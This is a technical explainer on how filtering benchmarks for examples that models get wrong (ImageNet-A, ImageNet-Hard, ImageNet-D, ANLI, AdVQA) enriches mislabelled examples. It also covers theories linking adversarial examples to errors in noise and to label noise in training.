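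The 8.1 points also reflect a kind of shift, because keeping more of the doubtful pictures changes the distribution Q even if every label is right. This shift was an accident of sampling rather than a change in the world, so the 8.1 points are weak evidence of how well a model would perform with new cameras or places. They do show that its accuracy depends heavily on how clear the pictures are.

Models lose 5 to 8 points under a single set of labels, while trained people lose almost nothing, and this is the best evidence that the pictures themselves account for part of the drop. Some of that loss could still come from years of tuning models on the original pictures, which would have inflated their original scores. The comparison with people can't rule this out, because people never tuned themselves on the test set. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photo filters and unusual poses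 as possible causes, but selection frequency doesn't distinguish between them, so the loss can't be assigned to any particular property of the pictures.

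## Test sets made of examples that models get wrong

ImageNet-V2 was meant to match the difficulty of ImageNet's pictures, but its pictures turned out harder. Other benchmarks are made hard on purpose. When the best models get nearly everything in a test set right, builders can quickly make a harder one by running some models on a large pool of labelled examples and keeping those the models get wrong. Such a rule is a failure screen, and the examples it keeps are its survivors. The builders hope that the survivors are difficult, but some may be easy examples with wrong labels, because a correct answer then counts as an error.

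### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built the best-known test set of this kind, ImageNet-A. They wanted unedited photographs that people recognise and models do not. They chose 200 of ImageNet's classes, avoiding ones that are easily confused, and proceeded as follows:

1. They downloaded pictures that users of websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled or tagged with one of the classes.
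2. They ran two versions of the network ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They deleted the picture if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. They kept at most 15 pictures for each kind of confusion, so that no single mistake would dominate.
4. Graduate students, who had memorised the classes, picked clear pictures that showed only one of them.

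Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies. Keeping only those the networks got wrong left 8,925, the limit on confusions cut that to 1,452, and the students picked 80. The finished set has 7,500 pictures across all classes. DenseNet-121, a network that wasn't used in the screen, got about 2% of them right, compared with over 90% for typical networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right. The best recent models do about as well. In a 2026 test by Guo, the top model scored 91.5% on a sample of 600 pictures.

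### Whether a natural picture can be adversarial

There is some dispute about the word "adversarial" in the title, and the current version of the paper mostly calls the pictures "adversarially filtered" instead. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) for a broad definition based on purpose, which doesn't require the input to be a slightly altered copy of another. Goodfellow's example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading model described only as "material". It counts as adversarial because Goodfellow went looking for a strange setting that would fool the model.

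Security provides another argument for this view. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) find it unclear why errors on slightly perturbed inputs are a different kind of security problem from other errors. An attacker who can submit any picture doesn't need to alter pixels if an ordinary photograph causes the desired error. In this sense, ImageNet-A is an attack on ResNet-50 in which the attacker may choose any suitable photograph on the web.

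By contrast, *MagNet* (2017), which proposes a defence against attacks, counts an input as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong and it does not occur naturally. One reason given is that searching natural pictures for errors takes too much human labour, though Hendrycks and colleagues have since shown that a few graduate students can do it in several months. The better reason is that errors on natural pictures are ordinary test errors and don't need another name. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) instead defines a natural adversarial example as any realistic picture that a classifier gets wrong. Under this definition, every classifier has zero accuracy on its own natural adversarial examples. Goodfellow's definition avoids this because it requires only the intention to fool the model.

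Other papers use "natural adversarial" in different ways. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), a natural adversarial image is a misclassified picture that an imperceptible change would *correct*. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes ImageNet-A's pictures as having a natural "perturbation", and suggests that this is often a texture typical of another class. But these pictures have no unperturbed originals to compare them with, so we can't measure the perturbation or limit its size.

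The kind of robustness these pictures test depends on when they were chosen, not on what they look like. For every model except ResNet-50, ImageNet-A is a fixed distribution shift, and Taori and colleagues accordingly list "adversarially filtered shifts" as a category in their study of natural shifts. Goodfellow points out that the order of moves also determines how hard the defender's task is. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. A good score on ImageNet-A is therefore little evidence that a new model would withstand a fresh search for photographs that fool it.

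### ImageNet-D and ImageNet-Hard

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) screened generated pictures instead of photographs. They gave the image generator Stable Diffusion prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", which paired 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials. The object in the prompt was used as the label. CLIP got 94% to 96% of the resulting pictures right. Zhang and colleagues kept pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong, then asked people to check them, which left 4,835.

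Wrong labels are a particular risk here because a generator doesn't always draw what the prompt describes. Suppose that 1% of the generated pictures lack the labelled object and that CLIP gets 5% of all pictures wrong. CLIP's prediction would almost never match the label on the faulty pictures, so they would make up about a fifth of its errors. The human check should remove most of them, but it was fairly lenient because workers could accept a picture if its main object could serve the function of the labelled one.

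*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) draws on seven existing test sets, including ImageNet's validation pictures and ImageNet-A. Its creators showed CLIP 324 crops of each picture, at 36 zoom levels and nine positions, and kept only the 13,925 pictures for which CLIP got every crop wrong. They removed 295 that were obviously unusable, such as an entirely black picture labelled "great white shark". One creator then flagged 3,133 pictures with doubtful labels, and they removed 2,280 of these after students had reviewed them. Removing another 370 from classes that overlap, such as "tub" and "bathtub", left 10,980. The creators estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong.

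Hendrycks et al. and Zhang et al. both show that the selected examples are also hard for models that weren't used to select them, and see this as a sign that models share weaknesses. But wrong labels would have the same effect. If a picture shows a monitor and no desk but is labelled "desk", every model that recognises the monitor is marked wrong.

### Why failure screens collect wrong labels

Suppose a pool holds N examples and a share π of them have wrong labels. Let f be the share of all examples that survive the screen, and c the share of *mislabelled* examples that survive. Then fN examples survive, of which πcN are mislabelled. Dividing the second number by the first gives the error rate among the survivors:

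θ = πc / f

The screen raises the error rate if c is greater than f, that is, if mislabelled examples survive more often than correctly labelled ones. We should expect this with any reasonably good model, since such a model gets most correctly labelled examples right and can match a wrong label only by making the same mistake.

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, using ReImageNet's labels as the main ground truth and ReaL's as a second one. All 66 networks trained with ImageNet's labels failed on 1,892 of the pictures, or about 3.8%. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those had a wrong ImageNet label, compared with 11.1% of the whole pool. With ReaL's labels as the ground truth, the figure was 69%.

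Rearranging the formula gives c = θf/π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21, so about 21% of the mislabelled pictures survived, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

The other 79% of the mislabelled pictures dropped out because at least one network returned the picture's wrong label. These networks learned from training labels with many of the same mistakes, so they can be expected to repeat some of them. Even filtering with a single ImageNet network typically keeps only about half of the mislabelled pictures.

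A benchmark builder wants correctly labelled pictures of a single class that no network could name, but only 11% of the survivors fit that description. Besides the 61% with wrong labels, 26% have a correct label but show objects from several classes, so a model can be marked wrong for naming a different object in the picture. For 71% of the survivors, at least one of the 66 networks named a class that was in the picture.

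The problem is worse with better models, because improving a model removes errors on correctly labelled pictures but leaves many of the "errors" on mislabelled ones. On the ImageNet validation pictures, 18% of AlexNet's errors are on mislabelled pictures, compared with 42% for the most accurate of the 66 networks.

The exact percentages depend on the two relabelings, which model suggestions influenced to some extent. If the suggestions made annotators more likely to side with the models, 61% is somewhat too high, but this bias is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 11%.

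### Predicting the error rate from the number of survivors

Guo ran 482 screens with the 66 networks, varying how many networks had to fail on a picture and on how many crops each had to fail. The error rate among the pictures a screen kept depended mainly on how many it kept. Each time the share kept halved, the error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4.

This corresponds to a power law for c. For screens that require several models to fail, Guo's fit is approximately

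c = 1.48 × f^0.581

ImageNet-D keeps an image only if four models all get it wrong. When Guo applied this rule to ImageNet's validation images, 10.8% of them met it, so the fit gives c = 0.405. The predicted error rate is then 0.111 × 0.405 / 0.108, or about 42%, and the measured rate was 41.4%.

To test whether the curve holds for other models, Guo built 213 screens from 22 models that match pictures with captions, and 181 screens from 14 models trained on very large collections and then adapted to ImageNet. The predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for each group. This is good evidence that the curve doesn't depend on the choice of models, but all of these screens used the same pictures. The curve also only describes the range Guo studied. The error rate predicted by the formula above reaches 100% when about 1.3% of the pictures survive, which there is no reason to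 believe.

Its predictions are much less reliable for some other screens and pools:

| Screen | Share surviving | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule on ImageNet | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule on ImageNet | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule on ImageNet, 200 possible answers | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| The same rule with 1,000 possible answers | 6.9% | about 32% | 28.1% |
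| ImageNet-V2, one ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, at least 50 of 66 networks fail | 20.6% | 33.5% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 networks fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The largest discrepancy is for ImageNet-A's rule, which lets the network choose among only 200 classes. A network that would have confused a correctly labelled picture with one of the other 800 classes can now get it right. But if a mislabelled picture really belongs to one of those 800 classes, the network can no longer give the true answer and may give the recorded label instead. The restriction therefore cuts f to about a third and c by slightly more, so θ hardly changes. Few pictures pass this screen, but it doesn't select more strongly for wrong labels.

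On CIFAR-10, the curve is wrong in the other direction. Only 0.8% of the labels are wrong, but the strictest screens built from the most accurate classifiers let through 13 to 36 pictures, and about half of these were mislabelled. Guo's explanation is that good classifiers almost never fail on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, so wrong labels account for much of what gets through.

The strict ImageNet-V2 screens also kept more wrong labels than predicted, judged by the earlier relabelling by Anzaku and colleagues. About 41% of the pictures marked as mislabelled in that work remained after screening with all 66 networks, roughly twice the share on ImageNet. One possible reason is that the networks had learned ImageNet's labelling mistakes, which differ from ImageNet-V2's. However, when Guo used two AI models as judges instead, the measured label error rate for the strictest screen was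 53%, slightly below the predicted 58%. The size and even the direction of the prediction error therefore depend on how wrong labels are identified.

### How many labels are wrong in the released benchmarks

Applying a benchmark's rule to ImageNet does not measure the benchmark's own error rate, because its builders used other pictures and checked them afterwards. Guo therefore also examined the released sets.

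About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, so ReImageNet's labels are available for that half. Guo matched 5,646 pictures to their originals, and 5,464 of them had a decided annotation. For 32% of those 5,464, ImageNet-Hard accepts no correct answer, even though its builders had already removed thousands of pictures. That is more than twice the 14.7% that the builders estimated for the whole benchmark, but they did not describe the inspection behind their estimate, so the two figures may not be based on the same standard.

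For the other half, a volunteer labelled 200 pictures without seeing any model's answers, and could decide on 143. The label was wrong for 41% of those. The rate was 66% for pictures from ObjectNet, but ObjectNet's photographers knew what they were photographing, so a "wrong" label there may correctly name an object that nobody can recognise from the picture.

The same volunteer found wrong labels in 10% of the 140 ImageNet-A pictures that they could decide on, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. This is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%, so there is no measurable enrichment in wrong labels. The evidence is not very precise, though, because the interval includes double ImageNet's 6.5% error rate for the same 200 classes, and the volunteer was unsure about another 60 pictures. Still, 10% is well below the 24.1% that ImageNet-A's rule produced on ImageNet without manual selection. Much of the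 difference is probably due to the students who picked clear pictures, although the two pools may also have had different error rates to begin with.

Guo also used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge ImageNet-A's labels. Guo counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it, and this method caught only one of the 14 errors that the volunteer had found.

### What corrected labels change

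The effect of correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels on accuracy depends on whether the old labels still count. Guo scored 103 models on the half of the test set that comes from ImageNet. When the new labels counted in addition to the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this method still gives credit for matching original labels that are wrong. When only the classes actually in the picture counted, the same model's accuracy rose just from 64.3% to 65.3% on the 4,767 pictures that show at least one ImageNet class. Relabelling turned 26% of its errors into correct answers and 13% of its correct answers into errors, and these changes nearly cancelled.

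Rankings changed little. Under the strict scoring, Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.93, so about 96% of model pairs kept their order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

Correcting the labels had a larger effect on effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy beyond what its original ImageNet accuracy predicts. Across all of ImageNet-Hard, it raised the average for the 22 models that match pictures with captions from −3.7 to +2.1 points. These models appear less robust than ordinary ImageNet networks under the original labels but more robust under the corrected ones.

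The change of sign is uncertain, however. On the half with human corrections, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 and stayed negative. On the other half, it rose from +6.5 to +14.7, but those corrections came from the AI judges, which chose among classes that a caption-matching model had helped to propose. Even with perfect labels, the benchmark would compare CLIP's relatives unfairly with other models, because its screen kept only pictures that CLIP got wrong. The version of CLIP that built ImageNet-Hard scores 1.86% on it, and a higher-resolution version scores 2.02%, while the best model in the original paper scores 39%.

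Some pictures are still hard for models after wrong labels are removed. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet pictures that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong and kept the 444 for which the original label was the only class given in both relabelings. Thirty-six other models got 22% of the 5,735 pictures right, 44% of the 444, and 79% of all ImageNet validation pictures.

### Filtered text datasets

Builders of language benchmarks also select examples that models get wrong. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied one method for doing this, AFLite, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of random parts of the data, then removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats this with the remaining examples until few easy ones are left.

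They applied AFLite to four test sets, using each of 18 language models as the filter. Two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, test natural language inference, which means deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%.

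Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI example, so Phang and colleagues could check how much the annotators agreed. They agreed less on the examples that stronger filters kept. This fits Guo's results, but people can disagree about an example whose label is correct. Phang and colleagues say the remaining examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and their data do not show which.

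The rankings were also unstable. With a strong filter, all models scored within about ten points of each other on MNLI and SNLI, so a few examples could change the order. Nearly every model fell several places on examples filtered by a version of itself. ImageNet-Hard likewise tests CLIP on images that a version of CLIP filtered.

### When people check every failure

Builders can also ask people to write new examples that fool a model, instead of filtering existing ones. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for natural language inference in *Adversarial NLI*. A writer received a passage and a target label, and wrote statements until the model got one wrong or the attempts ran out. Two other people then judged the statement without the model, and a third broke ties. One passage was about melee weapons, which are used for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer's statement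 was that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The model labelled this true, one checker judged it undecidable, and the other two agreed with the writer that it was false.

Nie and colleagues repeated the process three times, with a stronger model in each round:

| Round | Examples where the model disagreed with the writer | Errors that the checkers confirmed | Share of disagreements not confirmed |
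|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 51% |

Between the first two rounds, confirmed errors fell by more than half, while unconfirmed ones fell by a quarter. We would expect this from a better model, given θ = πc/f, but the writers also got more attempts in the second round. Without the checkers, about half of the examples in the later rounds would have had labels that other people did not confirm. Nie and colleagues used only confirmed examples in the test sets.

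Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, used a similar procedure to build AdVQA, a set of questions about photographs. Writers asked the model 75,669 questions and marked its answers to 33,074 of them as wrong. At least two other people then had to agree that a question was valid, meaning that the picture was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. These checkers also judged whether the model's answer was really wrong. This left 28,522 questions, and ten more people answered each one.

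The answers in AdVQA were less disputed than those in VQA v2, the ordinary collection of such questions. Guo had expected the opposite, because AdVQA's questions had all fooled a model. Fewer than half of the annotators agreed on the most common answer for 10.5% of AdVQA's questions, compared with 19.2% of VQA v2's. But when Guo kept only the VQA v2 questions that six models all got wrong, without any human check, the share was 66%. AdVQA's different photographs and possibly more specific questions could explain some of the gap, but the most likely reason for such a large difference is that other people checked AdVQA's questions.

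Human checks do not stop a test set from being biased against the model its writers were trying to fool. That model scored 10.3% on AdVQA. The same kind of model, retrained from a different random starting point, scored 26.6%, about the same as most others. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the writers had partly learned the quirks of one particular model. The retrained model also had a small advantage, because the researchers had used AdVQA's validation questions to select its best version.

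People also checked ImageNet-Hard's pictures, but about a third of the labels were still wrong. This may be because pictures stayed in the test set by default. One person decided which pictures needed a second opinion, and more than 10,000 others never got one. *Adversarial NLI* and AdVQA included an example only after other people had confirmed it, and ImageNet-A included a picture only after a student had picked it. However, this stricter practice also excludes examples that have a correct answer but are hard for people to judge.

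## Whether the three kinds of error share causes

When a failure screen picks up mislabeled examples, testers mistake one kind of error for another because of how they count. According to two theories, the errors themselves share a cause. One traces adversarial examples to the mistakes a classifier makes on images with random noise, a simple kind of distribution shift. The other traces them to wrong labels in the training data. If either theory fully explained adversarial examples, a tester could measure one kind of error and infer another from it.

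### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make the first argument in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They ask whether the errors that attackers find are surprisingly close to the original picture, given how often the same classifier fails in random noise. The argument runs as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to a picture many times. Each of its n numbers changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The classifier gets a share p of these noisy copies wrong.
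2. The noise doesn't change what the picture shows, so every noisy copy keeps the original label.
3. Near the picture, the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat.
4. The distance d from the clean picture to that boundary then follows from p and σ.

To cross a flat boundary, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. It exceeds d with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to p and solving for d gives

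d = −σΦ⁻¹(p)

For p = 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about −2.33, so for noise with σ = 0.1 the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.23. The noise vector is usually much longer, with a typical length of σ√n, because it also has components in every other direction.

| Input | Numbers in the input | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three measurements | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
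| 224 × 224 colour picture | 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 |

A classifier can therefore withstand 99% of random changes of length 39 and still fail on a well-chosen change less than a hundredth as long. This contrast is to be expected when the boundary is flat and the space has many dimensions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* calls it intriguing that only very strong random noise fools a network, while nearly every picture has a tiny adversarial perturbation.

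Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to the error they found was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest known errors were farther away than predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

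One of their examples is a picture of a panda. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to target any class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A flat boundary that close would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. So either the network often classifies the noisy copies as "indri", or the boundary isn't flat there.

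### What holds without a flat boundary

Part of the argument needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. Suppose an attacker starts from the noisy copies instead of the clean picture, and the classifier gets a share p of them wrong, with p below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. This holds for any boundary because no error region with the same probability is farther from a typical copy than one that fills everything on one side of a flat boundary.

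At σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, half of the noisy copies are therefore within 0.23 of an error. To raise that median distance to 0.5, RobustBench's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, developers would have to reduce p to at most Φ(−5), or about three in ten million. The networks in the paper have far higher error rates. Ford and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures. They also estimated the median distance for five networks, and all were already close to the bound, so noisy pictures could become much harder to attack only if the networks made fewer errors in noise.

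However, robustness benchmarks attack clean pictures, which the inequality does not cover. A classifier could be right about everything within 5.7 of a clean CIFAR-10 picture and wrong about everything farther away. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies would land beyond 5.7, so p would be the same as before, but the error nearest the clean picture would be about 25 times as far away as with a flat boundary. Real networks don't look like this, but only experiments can show that. The claim about clean pictures depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which is an observation about particular networks.

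An adversarially trained MNIST network withstands small attacks much better than an ordinary one but does no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is not flat.

They also suggest testing new defences on noisy images, which takes little computation. Several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had seemed to work only because of gradient masking, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Failing this test is a reason to doubt a defence but doesn't prove it ineffective, since the MNIST network would also fail and it does resist small attacks.

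### Whether robustness carries over

If two kinds of error have the same cause, training that reduces one should reduce the other. This mostly holds for image noise and adversarial attacks. Adversarial training improved the performance of Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on noisy and blurred images, and training on Gaussian noise made networks moderately harder to attack.

Both methods made networks less accurate on pictures with fog or altered contrast. On the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate and the ordinary one 86%. Training an ImageNet network on noise raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over five strengths, but lowered its accuracy on fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. The gain on noise was also sensitive to small changes in the images. At the highest strength, the network was 57% accurate when the researchers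 added the noise directly, but 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which have the same noise followed by JPEG compression and look almost identical to people.

The formula linking p and d assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction. Most accidental changes to an input are not, which supports Scher and Trügler's distinction between distance and the chance of an accidental flip. Suppose one prediction is 1 unit from a boundary, in a direction where measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and another is 2 units from a boundary, in a direction where the standard deviation is 2. Measurement error will practically never flip the first, but it will flip the second 16% of the time, even though the second is farther from a boundary.

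The link to natural shifts is weaker still. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between robustness to PGD attacks and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, compared with 0.24 for corruptions. A model's robustness to attacks is therefore almost useless for predicting how it will handle newly collected photographs.

Other shifts give different results. On the worst frames of the two video test sets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. This makes sense, because neighbouring frames differ only slightly. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate on these frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average, because they started from a lower accuracy. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart.

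*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 ImageNet models and reports that, among those with the same architecture, models that resist attacks better tend to handle natural changes worse. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature an attacker can easily disturb may still hold up under other changes. For example, a faint texture in a scan could be easy to erase on purpose and still survive a change of contrast.

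### Attacks on shifted pictures

A defended classifier may also face attacks on unfamiliar pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 defended networks for this in *OODRobustBench*. Using RobustBench's perturbation budgets, they attacked pictures from natural-shift test sets, such as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-R, and 15 kinds of corrupted pictures. This takes 80 rounds of attacks per network, so they replaced AutoAttack with a method that is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

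Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks defended in ℓ∞, 20 points for those defended in ℓ2, and 27 points for ImageNet networks. The published scores of three CIFAR-10 networks, listed here by training method, can be used to separate the effect of the shift from that of the attack:

| Network | Clean accuracy, original → shifted | Robust accuracy, original → shifted | Share of correct answers lost to the attack, original → shifted |
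|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 24% → 42% |
| HAT | 88.1% → 69.4% | 60.9% → 35.1% | 31% → 49% |
| FBF | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 48% → 61% |

Under the shift, the network classifies fewer pictures correctly to begin with, and the attack then causes errors on a larger share of those. A tester who measured only clean accuracy under shift and robust accuracy on the original pictures would miss the second effect.

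Li and colleagues also found that the most robust networks lose the most robustness under distribution shift. Weak networks tend to show smaller raw drops because they have less robustness to lose, but the pattern also holds for BDM and FBF when the loss is measured in odds. Under shift, the odds of withstanding an attack fall to 33% of their original value for BDM, the more robust of the two, and to 44% for FBF.

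For most networks, robust accuracy on the original pictures has a close to linear relationship with robust accuracy on shifted ones, so it predicts the latter well. HAT is an exception, because its robust accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of 9. Based on the flat-boundary argument, however, one would expect the best transfer for this kind of change.

Robustness to the usual distance-limited attacks correlated only weakly with robustness to unfamiliar ones, such as changing a picture's colours or slightly warping it. A network trained with a method called HE ranked 70th on the original benchmark but third once both kinds of shift counted, because it reached 46.2% under unfamiliar attacks, compared with 35.8% for BDM.

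### How wrong training labels can create vulnerability

Large networks can learn every label in their training set, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new pictures, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that learning the wrong labels makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. If a network has learned to label one picture of a panda "gibbon", an attacker can alter other panda pictures to be closer to that one until the network labels them "gibbon" too.

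Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose the data lie in k clusters of equal probability, each with radius r and containing only one class. Somebody flips each training label with probability η, and a classifier then fits all m training labels perfectly. If

m ≥ (k/η) · ln(k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cluster contains at least one training example with a flipped label. Any two points in a cluster are at most 2r apart, so an attacker with a budget of 2r can reach a wrong answer from every input.

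With 100 clusters, 1% flipped labels and δ = 5%, about 76,000 training examples are enough. Each cluster then has about 760 examples, with seven or eight mislabelled on average. The classifier's ordinary error rate could still be zero, because it may be wrong only at the exact points where it learned a wrong label, and a new picture almost never matches one of those points exactly.

Such a classifier also makes almost no errors in Gaussian noise, although an attacker can always fool it, so its adversarial examples don't come from errors in noise. In Ford and colleagues' theory, errors fill a large region behind a flat boundary, whereas this classifier's errors lie in tiny pockets around mislabelled examples.

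Sanyal and colleagues ran a small experiment to look for the pockets. They made 4,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, flipped some of the labels and trained a network to fit them all. With the strongest image noise, the test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates, but the error under attack jumped. When they plotted the network's internal features, most of the adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. There were far fewer adversarial examples earlier in training, when the network had learned the two digits but not yet the flipped labels. With very weak image noise, the copies were so alike that the network couldn't learn the flipped labels, and it stayed robust.

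On the full MNIST dataset, the error under attack likewise rose much faster with label noise than the ordinary test error did.

Adversarial training partly prevents a network from learning wrong labels. When Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of MNIST's training pictures random labels, an ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were among the randomised ones. Sanyal and colleagues take this as evidence that robust training avoids memorising some label noise. But about 9,000 pictures had random labels, of which roughly 8,100 would have been wrong, so the network still learned nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

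Adversarial training's resistance to fitting wrong labels also partly explains why it lowers clean accuracy. A network can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on an unusual picture, such as a rare kind of cat, so it resists fitting both. Sanyal and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 training pictures an adversarially trained network failed to fit were more unusual than average. Some closely resembled test pictures that this network got wrong and an ordinary one got right.

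### How much this explains

The assumption about clusters is strong, and nobody has shown that photographs form a modest number of tight, single-class clusters in pixel space. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) drop this assumption in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. Their result covers any two-class problem whose inputs fit into N balls, each with a radius of half the attacker's budget. If a classifier perfectly fits about (8N/η) · ln(2N/δ) noisy labels, its adversarial risk is at least one quarter with probability 1 − δ.

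The theorem's weakness is that N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the theorem would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training pictures, but the effect appears with 50,000. A sharper proof wouldn't help without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal construct a problem in which some classifier fits exponentially many noisy labels and almost no input is vulnerable, because the wrong answers are confined to tiny regions that an attacker can't reach.

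The theorem therefore can't explain why real networks suffer so much sooner. Paleka and Sanyal suspect the cause is how networks fill in the space between training examples. In their illustration, all data lie on a line, and a classifier fits each wrong label with a T-shaped region. The stem touches the line at one point, so the classifier hardly ever errs on ordinary data. The wide bar lies just above the line, where an attacker can reach it from many nearby points. This doesn't prove that networks behave the same way, but experiments by others also suggest that networks behave more smoothly away from the data. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a compatible result, showing that fitting the noise is enough to make adversarial risk grow very large in a problem where the true rule is robust.

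The effect of label noise on adversarial risk also depends on the kind of noise. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random label flips cause at least half as much adversarial risk as flips chosen by an adversary, given twice as many flips and somewhat more training data. Human labelling mistakes can do less harm because they tend to fall on unusual images, which have few similar images for an attacker to start from.

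When three annotators labeled CIFAR-10 by majority vote, about 9% of the labels were wrong. A network trained to fit these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while uniformly random errors at the same rate clearly reduced robustness. On CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the human labels were wrong, random errors again reduced robustness more than human errors did.

This limits how much of ordinary networks' vulnerability bad labels can explain. If human errors in 9% of the labels hardly matter on CIFAR-10, the much rarer errors in its original labels can't matter much either, yet undefended networks trained on those labels have a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack. Sanyal and colleagues agree that label noise is only one cause and that removing it would not make a network robust. They found that how finely the classes are divided also has an effect. When they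 trained a network on CIFAR-100's 100 classes and then merged its answers into broader groups, it was harder to attack than a network trained on the broader groups directly.

### Robust overfitting

Wrong labels may also enter during adversarial training. If training goes on long enough, robust overfitting occurs: robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on the test images.

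Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) propose in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that label noise helps explain robust overfitting. If attacked training pictures of horses look 10% like dogs, keeping the label "horse" for all of them has the same effect as mislabelling 10% of them. Their lower bound on this noise grows with the ambiguity of the original pictures and, when the perturbation budget is small, with the budget. In their experiments, robust overfitting was also weaker with smaller budgets and clearer pictures.

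To isolate the effect, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures once, with a budget of 16/255, and trained a network on the results in the ordinary way. The network overfitted, while one trained on pictures with Gaussian noise did not, even at a strength of 80/255. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Unlike Gaussian noise, attacks also add traces of other classes that a network responds to, whether or not people can see them. The attack budget was also twice the usual one.

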